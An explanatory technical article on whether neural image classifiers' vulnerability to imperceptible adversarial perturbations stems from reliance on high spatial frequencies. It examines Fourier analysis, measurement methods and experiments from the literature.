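# Frequency-domain explanations of why neural networks are sensitive to changes people do not notice

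## Spatial frequency, adversarial examples and the argument that links them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs, such as a picture of a cat with a faint pattern added. A person still sees a cat, but an image classifier (a program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list) labels it "truck". Most such classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match labels supplied by people.

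One family of explanations for why neural networks are sensitive to changes people do not notice is based on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles a pattern makes across an image. Coarse patterns have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones. According to these explanations, networks rely on fine detail that people barely perceive, so a small change to that detail misleads the network without affecting the person. The idea is rather hard to test, partly because "high frequency" means different things in different papers.

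### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel. The same image is also a sum of waves, which are striped patterns that brighten and darken smoothly, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. The mathematics magazine *Plus* compares them to "ripples on a sheet". Converting pixels to waves loses no information. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, call the conversion a change of basis, meaning that it describes the same picture in different coordinates.

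The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains. For an image x of M by N pixels, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write it as

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine, which together describe a wave that makes u cycles along one side of the image and v along the other. The transform multiplies the image by this wave pixel by pixel and adds up the products to get F(u,v). The total is large if the image brightens and darkens in step with the wave, and near zero otherwise. Each F(u,v) is a complex number, called a coefficient. Its magnitude is the wave's amplitude, its angle (the phase) determines where the crests fall, and its squared magnitude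 is the power.

The method works because the waves are orthogonal. MIT's course handout *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) shows that the product of two different waves sums to zero over the grid, so each coefficient measures only its own wave. Adding all the waves back together and dividing by MN returns the original pixels. A researcher can therefore delete any number of waves and turn the rest back into a picture.

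"Fine detail" in this sense is not the same as small objects or surface texture. One of the MIT examples, a vertical line one pixel wide, contains every horizontal frequency in equal measure. The sharp edges of large objects also spread over many frequencies, so the high-frequency part of a photograph often looks like a line drawing when its contrast is increased.

### Filters and units

A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light half and one for the dark. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take images 224 pixels wide, so the finest wave that fits across the image has 112 cycles. This limit, half the sampling rate, is called the Nyquist frequency (Brown University lecture slides, 2019). A pattern too fine for the pixel grid reappears as a coarser one, an error known as aliasing.

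A low-pass filter sets every coefficient above some cutoff to zero and transforms back, which leaves a blurred image. A high-pass filter sets the coefficients below the cutoff to zero instead. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits each image at a radius r around zero frequency. Coefficients within r make up the low-frequency component, the rest make up the high-frequency component, and the two add up to the original. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses a square of width B instead of a circle, so its "bandwidth" is not the same measure as the "radius" in the other paper.

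The image size matters even more. Wang and colleagues used r = 12 on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. At that width, the Nyquist frequency is 16 cycles per image and a wave of 12 cycles repeats every 2.7 pixels, so frequencies above the cutoff carry the finest detail the image can hold. On a 224-pixel photograph, a wave of 12 cycles repeats every 19 pixels, and the "high-frequency component" would include nearly everything except the broad layout of the scene.

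Cycles per image is a suitable unit for networks, which have no viewing distance. What people can see depends on cycles per degree of the visual field, which changes with their distance from the image. If a 224-pixel image spans 8 degrees, its finest horizontal wave has 14 cycles per degree; from twice as far away, the same wave has about 28. Vision scientists also measure frequency in octaves, where each octave is a doubling. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested people and networks with noise in seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7 and so on up to 112 cycles per image.

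### How photographs and noise fill the spectrum

The power in natural images falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, found this pattern in six photographs of outdoor scenes in England and Greece, and noted that some scenes, such as the night sky, would not fit. Six is a small sample, but later work supports the finding. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports the same slope, close to −2 on logarithmic axes, over 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes the law as remarkably robust and cites the explanation that a natural image is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

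A 1/f² spectrum has a tidy consequence, which Field derived. Waves with frequencies close to f occupy a thin ring in the plane of coefficients, and the ring's circumference is 2πf. If the power at each point is k/f², the energy between f and 2f is

$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{k}{f'^2}\,2\pi f'\,df' = 2\pi k\ln 2$$

which does not depend on f. Every octave holds the same energy. By Parseval's theorem, which equates the summed squares of the pixels with the suitably scaled summed power of the waves, every octave also accounts for the same share of the image's variance, the spread of its pixel values around their mean.

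A 224-pixel image of this kind spans log₂ 112, or about 6.8, octaves between 1 and 112 cycles per image, so each octave has about 15% of the variance. But the top octave, from 56 to 112, contains three quarters of the coefficients, because it is a ring with area π(112² − 56²) in a disc with area π112². White noise, an independent random number added to every pixel, has the same expected power at every coefficient, so about 75% of its energy falls in the top octave.

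| Band (cycles per image) | Share of the image's variance | Share of coefficients, and of white noise |
|---|---|---|
| 56–112 | 14.7% | 75% |
| 28–56 | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| 14–28 | 14.7% | 4.7% |
| 7–14 | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| 3.5–7 | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| 1.75–3.5 | 14.7% | 0.07% |
| 1–1.75 | 11.9% | 0.02% |

(The table leaves out the corners of the coefficient grid, where diagonal waves reach 158 cycles per image. With the corners included, about 80% of white noise and 17% of the image's variance lie above 56 cycles.)

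Faint white noise, in practice, mainly disturbs fine detail. If the noise has 1% of the image's variance overall, it has about 5% of the image's variance in the top octave and 0.02% between 3.5 and 7 cycles, a ratio 256 times smaller.

The example also shows why calling a perturbation "mostly high-frequency" means little without a baseline. A perturbation with half its energy in the top octave is much finer-grained than a photograph but coarser than white noise. Yin and colleagues sensibly use "high" and "low" relative to natural images, but by that standard even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency counts as high-frequency.

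### Attacks, adversarial training and corruptions

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input, within a size limit ε, to cause a model to err. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, defines the two standard measures of size. It defines the L2 size as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixel values, and the L∞ size as the largest change to any single value. A common limit is an L∞ size of 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. A 224-pixel-square colour image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by that much gives an L2 size of about 12 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

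Neither measure accounts for spatial frequency. A broad shading and a fine speckle can be the same size by both measures, though a person may find one far easier to see than the other.

Attackers who know the weights usually search by projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. The attacker starts near the image and repeats the step

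$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model with weights θ is from the correct label y. Its gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by α in that direction and then pulls the result back inside the allowed set S (the projection Π). Adversarial training runs this attack during learning and adjusts the weights on the perturbed images, so that the model minimises the worst loss the attack can find:

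$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Mądry and colleagues chose the set S as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and noted that better stand-ins were a matter for future work.

Common corruptions are degradations that aren't designed to fool a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set from 15 of them, including noise, blur, fog, lowered contrast and JPEG compression, each at five severities. A model's score on such a test is an average over corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst perturbation within a given limit. A model can therefore score well on the test and still fail badly on adversarial examples.

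### The argument in five premises

In 2019, Yin and colleagues called it a common hypothesis that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies. Several proposed defences relied on this hypothesis. They compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, on the assumption that compression removes the frequencies an attacker has changed.

Wang and colleagues give the fullest statement of the argument. They assume that people perceive only the low-frequency component of an image, while a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture) has access to both the low and high frequencies. Because people supply the labels, the labels depend only on the low frequencies. But the network is trained to use anything in the image that predicts the label, so it may come to rely on high frequencies that correlate with it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting,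 in which a network memorises accidents in the training set, because the high-frequency component may contain patterns that people cannot see but that also hold for new images. An attacker can then create adversarial examples by perturbing that component.

They add a short formal result. Suppose a network labels an image differently once a low-pass filter has removed the fine detail. The result assumes that a person sees both versions as the same picture with the same label. The network must then be wrong about at least one of them, so if the filtered version lies within the attacker's limit, the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. The logic is sound, but the condition about the limit is hard to meet. In the 1/f² example, if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, removing everything above 56 cycles per image shifts a typical pixel by about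 26 of the 255 brightness steps, while the usual limit is 8. For perturbations as small as those attackers use, support for the claim comes from the informal argument and from experiments.

Wang and colleagues offered this as one explanation among others, but some later papers have dropped that qualification. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents it as an established finding that reliance on high-frequency features makes models vulnerable to slight distortions. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for convolutional networks, filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability. Researchers are still studying the question, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examines it for vision-language models, which process pictures and text together.

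Spelled out, the argument has five premises, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Fine detail carries information about the label. The direct test is to train a classifier on high-frequency components alone, at a stated radius, and see whether it beats guessing on new images. Accuracy on the training images would prove nothing, because networks can memorise those.

2. People do not perceive or use fine detail. Perceiving and using need separate experiments. Contrast sensitivity, the faintness at which a person can still detect stripes of a given spacing, bears on perception. For use, an experimenter has to remove a band of frequencies, or bury it in noise, and check whether people still recognise the object. Someone may see the weave of a jacket perfectly well and never need it to know that it is a jacket.

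3. Classifiers trained for accuracy use fine detail. Useful information may be present and a given network may still ignore it, so the test has to involve ordinary networks trained on unfiltered images, with accuracy compared before and after the removal of a band. Adding a wave at some frequency and watching the errors rise is weaker evidence, because a strange pattern can upset a network that gets nothing useful from that band.

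4. Adversarial perturbations therefore lie at high frequencies. Here the baseline matters: 75% of the energy in the top octave is what white noise would give. The spectrum also depends on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, as Yin and colleagues point out, so one attack on one model cannot settle the matter. A more telling experiment confines the attacker to low frequencies and asks whether the attack still succeeds at the same size.

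5. A model weaned off fine detail would therefore be robust. Somebody has to reduce a model's reliance on high frequencies, confirm that the reliance really fell, and then attack the altered model afresh, with full knowledge of the alteration and with every frequency open to the attacker. Perturbations left over from the old model are too easy a test. Robustness to common corruptions needs separate measurement.

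The two "therefore"s do not follow without further premises. A network that relies on fine detail may also rely on coarse structure, and small changes to that structure may mislead it just as easily. Premises 1 to 3 do not rule this out. If such changes exist, an attacker who cannot use high frequencies can use low ones instead, and premise 5 is false even if every perturbation measured so far was high-frequency.

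## How to measure which frequencies a model depends on

Premise 3, that ordinary classifiers use fine detail, is a claim about frequency reliance, which is how much a model's accuracy depends on the information an image already contains in a frequency band. Most of the common methods instead measure frequency sensitivity, which is how much a model's output or error changes when an experimenter adds a perturbation of fixed size at a given frequency.

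Papers use similar terms for different claims about frequency. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether networks rely too heavily on high frequencies. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* uses "frequency bias" for the opposite claim, that networks exploit high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. "Spectral bias" means that networks learn functions that vary smoothly with their input before functions that vary rapidly. This tendency need not involve spatial frequencies in an image.

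### Adding a wave or a band of noise

The best-known measure of sensitivity is the Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues. For each frequency (i, j) they build a wave U whose squared pixel values sum to 1, and they add it to an image X:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The norm v sets the strength of the wave, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Each point (i, j) on the map shows the model's error rate when the corresponding wave is added to many images (1,000 from CIFAR-10, the whole validation set for ImageNet), with low frequencies at the centre.

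Theory supports using single waves. A convolution multiplies each wave in its input by a factor that depends only on that wave's frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato showed in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) that a single Fourier wave is the input change that most disturbs a stack of convolutions, provided the stack has no nonlinear steps or downsampling and its padding wraps around the edges of the image. Real networks have nonlinear steps, so for them the result only suggests that waves will be effective.

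Error rates change only when a perturbation pushes an image over the boundary between two classes, and they saturate. At a perturbation norm of 40 on ImageNet, Yin and colleagues measured at least 95% error over a large area of the map, which makes it hard to rank the frequencies there. They also mapped the layers inside a network, using the average distance between a layer's outputs for each clean image and its perturbed version. Those maps show changes too small to alter the predicted label.

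An experimenter can also add noise that fills a whole band. Yin and colleagues drew Gaussian noise for each colour channel, filtered it, rescaled it to a norm of 8 and added it to CIFAR-10 images. Because the rescaling fixes the total energy, a narrow band gets more energy per wave than a wide one. If the experimenter instead fixes the energy per wave, a wide band gets more noise in total, so the two designs can rank the same bands differently. Strong noise also masks the image information in its band, so Subramanian and colleagues could use octave-wide noise to look for the band that recognition depends on.

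### Gradients, attacks and interpolation

A heat map for a 224-pixel image takes thousands of tests. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) replaced these with one calculation per image. They proved that if the Fourier transform preserves lengths, applying it to the input gradient (the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each wave.

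Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for a labelled image and average it over the three colour channels.
2. Take its Fourier transform F(u,v) and compute the power of each coefficient.
3. Add up the power in each ring around zero frequency, where ring k holds every coefficient whose distance from the centre rounds to k.
4. Divide by the total power, leaving out zero frequency.

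$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

The model's "Fourier-sensitivity" is the average of these proportions over 1,000 validation images. It misses any sensitivity to patterns that raise one colour and lower another, because the colour channels are averaged first. And since the P_k are proportions, two models have the same profile even if one's gradient is ten times smaller at every frequency, though that model may be much harder to fool.

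Because the P_k can themselves be differentiated, Krishnamachari and colleagues could also train models towards a chosen profile. They add a penalty to the usual loss,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFS}}$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification loss. The low-frequency version of the penalty is the sum of P_k over all k above N/6, for an image N pixels wide. That cutoff is about 37 cycles per image at 224 pixels and about 5 at 32 pixels. The high-frequency version sums P_k below N/3, and the middle version sums everything outside the range from N/6 to N/3. An "all-frequency" version rewards an even spread of power over the rings. With λ at 0.5, heat maps of the retrained models moved in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the gradient profile and the heat map measure related things. A low-frequency penalty on proportions does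 not force the model to become less sensitive to fine detail, however. Training can also satisfy it by making the model more sensitive to coarse patterns.

A gradient describes only the effect of vanishingly small changes. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) also measured gradients along each wave in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, and warned that such measurements cover only "a very small corner" of robustness.

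Adversarial attacks test larger changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, attacked each image by projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and kept only the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They averaged each perturbation's power spectrum over the colour channels and expressed each frequency band as a share of the total. They call the result a "spatial frequency reliance profile", but in the terms used here it measures sensitivity, because the attack finds changes that move the output most, whether or not the model gets useful information from those frequencies.

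Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, used changes that occur between real photographs. They take two images from different classes and gradually replace one frequency band of the first with the same band of the second, leaving the other bands alone:

$$x(t)=x_1+t\,(x_2^k-x_1^k),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Here x₁ᵏ is the part of the first image in band k. (Their printed formula counts that part twice at the start of the path, but their description implies the version above.) They add up how far the model's score for a label moves along the path, up or down, and divide by the distance between the two bands:

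$$S^k=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\sum_q |z_{q+1}-z_q|}{\lVert x_1^k-x_2^k\rVert_2}\right]$$

The score after step q is z_q. The three bands run from 0 to 25%, 25 to 80% and 80 to 100% of the maximum frequency. The final measure is the low-band value divided by the high-band value. This also measures sensitivity, but to differences that occur in real photographs.

### Taking information away

To measure how much a network depends on each frequency band, Abello and colleagues removed one band at a time from the images and recorded how much accuracy fell. The network had been trained on unfiltered images. They also divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels, to find the bands where a small distortion reduces accuracy the most.

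The method has several variants. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, removed one frequency at a time and measured the drop in the score of the chosen class. They preferred this "occluded frequency" to gradients because tiny changes to an image can drastically alter gradient-based explanations. Chang and colleagues added bands one at a time and credited each with the accuracy it added, so a band's credit depends on the order. If the low and middle frequencies each contain enough information to identify a dog, the low band gets all the credit because it was added first.

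Yin et al. and Wang et al. trained and tested models on the same filtered images. This tests premise 1, but it does not show which frequencies a model relies on.

### A classifier on which the measures disagree

Two waves are enough to separate sensitivity from reliance. Let x_L be the strength of a coarse wave in an image and x_H the strength of a fine one. In pictures of cats they average +2 and +0.08, and in pictures of dogs −2 and −0.08. Within each class they vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, since fine waves in photographs are weak. The best linear classifier weights each wave by its class average divided by its variance, which gives 2 and 8. Only the ratio matters, so the classifier can answer "cat" whenever

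$$s=x_L+4x_H>0$$

It is right 98.4% of the time. The tests described above give these results:

| Test | Coarse wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit of the wave added | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy after adding 0.6 of the wave, sign at random | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy after setting the wave to zero | 78.8% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy points lost on removal, per unit of squared distortion | 3.9 | 44 |

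The fine wave matters far more in the heat-map test but hardly matters in the removal test, where the classifier loses only 0.7 points without it. An attacker with an L2 limit would put 94% of the perturbation's energy into the fine wave, and the gradient spectrum has the same split. The removal test measures reliance, but the last row shows that dividing the lost accuracy by the distortion, as Abello and colleagues did, brings it much closer to measuring sensitivity.

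This classifier is the best possible one for the data, so the disagreement is not due to a flaw in it. If a wave has class averages ±μ and standard deviation σ, its best weight is proportional to μ/σ², while its contribution to separating the classes depends on μ/σ. If every wave separated the classes equally well, the best weight would be proportional to 1/σ, which is proportional to frequency when power falls as 1/f². The classifier would then be most sensitive to the finest waves, even though it relied on each of them no more than on a coarse wave.

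Training settings change the picture again. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Godfrey and colleagues worked out the effect for a linear classifier whose input waves are uncorrelated. A penalty of strength λ multiplies the unpenalised weight by

$$\frac{\tau}{\lambda+\tau}$$

where τ is the wave's variance in the training images, so the weights on weak waves shrink most. In the case where all waves are equally informative, the largest weight then falls on waves whose variance equals λ, which may lie in the middle of the spectrum. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs can therefore have different sensitivity profiles merely because their penalties differ.

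Real networks show the same split. Chang and colleagues tested CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a written label. On the ImageNet-O photographs, a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 was about five times as sensitive to the high band as to the low one (0.0336 against 0.0064). But the low band alone gave 35.2% accuracy, while the middle band added 19.5 points and the high band only 1.7. This pattern did not hold on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard photographs, where the high band added more accuracy than the low band gave alone. Their averages over five datasets overstate the low band's contribution because they count its accuracy from zero, even though guessing scores 50% on the two datasets that have only two classes.

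Krishnamachari and colleagues used a regulariser to train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 so that its gradient was mainly at high frequencies. With everything above 5 cycles per image removed, this model scored 25.1% and the standard model 18.6%. With MobileNetV2, the scores were 36.1% and 18.3%. This suggests that the regulariser did not make the models rely more on fine detail, because removing that detail should then have hurt them more than the standard models.

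### Heat-map waves are easy to see

The waves used to make a typical heat map are plainly visible, but explanations of adversarial examples concern changes that people do not notice. On an image N pixels wide, a wave of norm v has a root-mean-square size of v/N per pixel. Yin and colleagues used v = 15.7 on 224-pixel images, which gives 0.07 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The crests and troughs are 0.099 from the mean, or 25 of the 255 brightness steps, which is a contrast of 20% on a mid-grey background. Their CIFAR-10 waves, with a norm of 4 on 32-pixel images, have a contrast of 35%.

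These figures depend on how the norm is defined. Yin and colleagues define it for a single-channel image and perturb each colour channel independently, so the norm over all three channels is √3 times larger, about 27. If 15.7 were the norm of the whole colour image, the contrast would be 11%. For comparison, the usual L∞ limit allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps, and Krishnamachari and colleagues used an L2 limit of 3 for adversarial training on ImageNet photographs. Yin and colleagues describe their strongest perturbations as preserving the content of the picture, which is fair, since a person can still name the object. But the stripes are visible, so a high error rate on such a map is not evidence about changes people do not notice.

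### Rings, bands and cutoffs

Most studies reduce a two-dimensional spectrum to a curve by grouping coefficients into rings. The ring at radius k contains roughly 2πk coefficients, so there are about ten times as many at radius 100 as at radius 10. Summing the power in each ring therefore makes a flat spectrum rise with frequency up to the Nyquist frequency, while averaging keeps it flat. For white noise in a 224-pixel image, the top octave accounts for 75% of the area under the curve with sums and 50% with averages.

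Whether a study sums or averages sensitivity can reverse its conclusion. Krishnamachari and colleagues summed and found that standard CIFAR-10 models are most sensitive to high frequencies, while Godfrey and colleagues averaged and found that the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 models generally falls with frequency. The averaging may explain only part of this conflict, because the two studies also used different networks, and Godfrey and colleagues noted that networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNets, can depart from their predictions. As a control, Godfrey and colleagues also measured untrained networks, most of which had a roughly flat averaged profile. Shao and colleagues describe their attack spectra as sums in one place and as averages in another. Their comparisons between models hold either way, but the shape of each curve depends on which they used.

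The all-frequency regulariser has the same complication. Its target is an equal share of power for every ring, but larger rings contain more waves, so each wave in them has less power on average. A model that meets the target exactly is therefore still more sensitive to a typical coarse wave than to a typical fine one.

Frequency bands of equal width hold very unequal shares of an image's variance. If a 224-pixel photograph has a 1/f² spectrum, the lowest third of the frequency radius holds 77% of the variance and the highest third holds 9%, although the highest third has five times as many coefficients. This makes it unfair to compare the damage from removing each one. Abello and colleagues therefore chose bands with equal energy, which they calculated from the average spectrum of each test set, leaving out zero frequency. They used ten bands for 160-pixel images and five for 32-pixel images.

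Their "energy", though, is the magnitude of a coefficient rather than its square. When power falls as 1/f², magnitude falls as 1/f, but the number of coefficients in a ring of fixed width grows in proportion to f, so each ring has about the same total magnitude. Dividing the spectrum into bands with equal total magnitude therefore gives bands of nearly equal width over most of the range, and the lowest of ten such bands contains more than half of the image's variance. If the bands had equal power instead, each would cover about the same number of octaves.

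The shape of a filter also affects which frequencies it keeps. To measure how much of a corruption is high-frequency, Yin and colleagues keep a square of 27 by 27 coefficients centred on the highest diagonal frequency of a 32-pixel image. This square excludes every wave with fewer than three cycles either across or down the image, including the finest vertical stripes, which make 16 cycles across and none down. White noise scores 71% on this measure.

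Wang, Yang and colleagues divided the change in each frequency coefficient by its size in the clean image, and concluded that attacks mostly alter middle and high frequencies. But almost any perturbation would look high-frequency by this measure. In an image whose power falls as 1/f², a coefficient at 56 cycles is 16 times smaller than one at 3.5 cycles, so the same change to both looks 16 times larger at 56 cycles.

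Frequency cutoffs in cycles per image do not transfer between image sizes. Rescaling them only partly solves this, because objects fill different amounts of the frame and tasks depend on different details. Abello and colleagues found that their results changed radically between datasets but much less between architectures.

### Filtered images and leaks between bands

A network trained on whole photographs has never seen one with a frequency band missing, so some of its drop in accuracy on filtered images may come from the input being unfamiliar. An experiment by Krishnamachari and colleagues helps show how large this effect could be. Their standard CIFAR-10 model fell from 94.9% to 18.6% when they removed everything above 5 cycles per image. A model trained on images filtered at the same radius scored 86.6% on whole images. Coarse structure is therefore enough to label most of the pictures,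 and the standard model's accuracy without fine detail fell further than the loss of information can explain.

Replacing the content of a frequency band may disrupt an image less than deleting it. Shao and colleagues scrambled the phases in a chosen band of their training images, moving each wave's crests at random but keeping its amplitude. This removes the structure in that band without changing the energy at any frequency. They found that it shifted their models' attack spectra more precisely than filtering did. The same method could be used in testing, although scrambled images, like filtered ones, are unusual.

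A perturbation can also change frequencies outside the band the experimenter chose. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so adding a wave to a bright sky cuts off its crests, which weakens the wave and adds others at different frequencies. Filtering can push pixels out of range in the same way. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels adds no real detail above 16 cycles per image, and shrinking an image removes or distorts its finest waves. JPEG compression rounds fine detail more heavily than large-scale structure, so a perturbation saved as a JPEG differs from the one the experimenter designed. Yin and colleagues applied their ImageNet corruptions in memory instead of using the published, compressed files.

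L∞ attacks use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which adds frequencies that the gradient does not contain. If the gradient is a sine wave of 10 cycles, its sign is a square wave, with 81% of its power at 10 cycles, 9% at 30, 3% at 50 and the rest at higher frequencies. The attack's spectrum then includes frequencies to which the model has no sensitivity. Researchers can check how much this matters in practice by repeating the attack with an L2 limit, which needs no sign step. Shao and colleagues did so and got very similar profiles.

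### What a measurement has to report

- The image size at the network's input, and whether filtering came before or after resizing, clipping and compression.
- The edges of each band in cycles per image, the shape of the filter, and the band's share of both the coefficients and the image's power.
- The size of any added perturbation, with the norm, the pixel scale and whether the figure applies to one colour channel or to all three. If the claim is about what people notice, the contrast and the viewing distance too.
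- Whether the curve shows sums or averages over rings, power or magnitude, and absolute values or proportions.
- A baseline that has gone through the same steps, such as white noise for an attack spectrum or an untrained network for a gradient.
- For a claim about reliance, the accuracy before and after removing the band, ideally next to the accuracy of a model trained on images that lack it.

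## Whether image classifiers use fine detail that people overlook

Yin and colleagues tested premise 1, that fine detail carries information about the label, by training ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs and testing them on new photographs filtered the same way. Severe high-pass filtering left images so faint that the researchers had to rescale them to unit variance to make the remaining detail visible. Networks still labelled about 50% of these images correctly, whereas guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. With severe low-pass filtering, which turned the photographs into blobs of colour, networks scored over 30%.

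This settles premise 1 for ImageNet, but coarse structure contains much of the same information, so fine detail can identify many objects by itself and still add little. Yin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with an input filter that passed only waves of up to 22 cycles in each direction, which is 4% of the coefficients of a 224-pixel image. It scored 70.8% on the standard test photographs, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a model limited to 7 cycles scored 92.4%, compared with 96.3% without the filter.

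The high-pass networks in that comparison are less informative than their name suggests. The one for ImageNet scored 75.0%, but its filter removed only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or exactly down the image, which make up 447 of the 50,176 coefficients.

### Why training on fine detail alone can seem to fail

Wang and colleagues, whose paper states the five-premise argument most fully, got much lower scores from a similar experiment. They split each CIFAR-10 image into low-frequency and high-frequency components at a radius r, trained ResNet-18 networks on one or the other, and tested them on unfiltered images.

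| Radius r (cycles per image) | Trained on low-frequency components | Trained on high-frequency components |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Every network in the table scored at least 93% on its own training images. But most of the high-pass networks did little or no better on ordinary images than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

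This does not contradict the 50% that Yin and colleagues found, because Yin and colleagues filtered their test images and Wang and colleagues did not. The test images therefore contained coarse structure that the high-pass networks had never learned to ignore, because their training images lacked it. In a 32-pixel image with a 1/f² spectrum, the frequencies up to 4 cycles hold about half of the variance, and those up to 12 cycles hold about 86%. Fine detail was probably also stronger in the training images than in the test images, since Wang and colleagues rescaled the filtered training images to the standard pixel range. The scores also did not rise with the amount of information in the training images. The network trained on frequencies above 16 cycles scored higher than those trained on frequencies above 8 and 12, although the training images for those two contained the same frequencies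 and more.

The low-pass networks had an easier test, because at r = 12 the unfamiliar fine detail made up only about 14% of the variance in a test image. The table is therefore poor evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that coarse structure generalises much better than fine detail. The conclusion may still be right, since Yin and colleagues, who filtered both sets of images, saw accuracy fall much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones.

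The table also does not show that fine detail in CIFAR-10 is useless. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares networks trained on filtered images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. Useful information was concentrated at low frequencies in SVHN but spread more widely over the spectrum in CIFAR-10.

### What ordinary networks lose without fine detail

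Premise 3 is about networks trained on whole images. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that such networks learn superficial patterns that training and test photographs happen to share. To test this, they needed a filter that would change an image's statistics but leave its objects recognisable. For the 32-pixel images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they chose low-pass filters with a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps 37% of the Fourier coefficients, and 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps 6%. They judged recognisability by eye, without an experiment on people.

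Their 200-layer networks had these accuracies:

| Training images | CIFAR-10, whole | CIFAR-10, low-pass | SVHN, whole | SVHN, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 94.8% | 76.6% | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| Whole, low-pass and randomly filtered | 94.6% | 92.8% | 98.1% | 95.1% |

Removing fine detail from the test images lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 18 percentage points. A network trained on low-pass images scored 92.9% on the same test, so missing information accounts for only about 2 of those points. The other 16 come from how the ordinary network had learned to classify images, which is good evidence for premise 3.

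Some of the loss is probably due to unfamiliar input. Jo and Bengio also deleted a random tenth of the coefficients, the same ones in every image. The ordinary network lost 6 points on these images, but a network trained on them classified them almost as well as the ordinary network classified whole ones. Training can easily remove the dependence on fine detail (last row of the table). A network trained on all three kinds of image did almost as well on whole photographs as the ordinary network, and about as well on low-pass ones as a network trained only on those. Jo and Bengio doubted that it had learned concepts any better, and thought it had only adapted to more kinds of image statistics.

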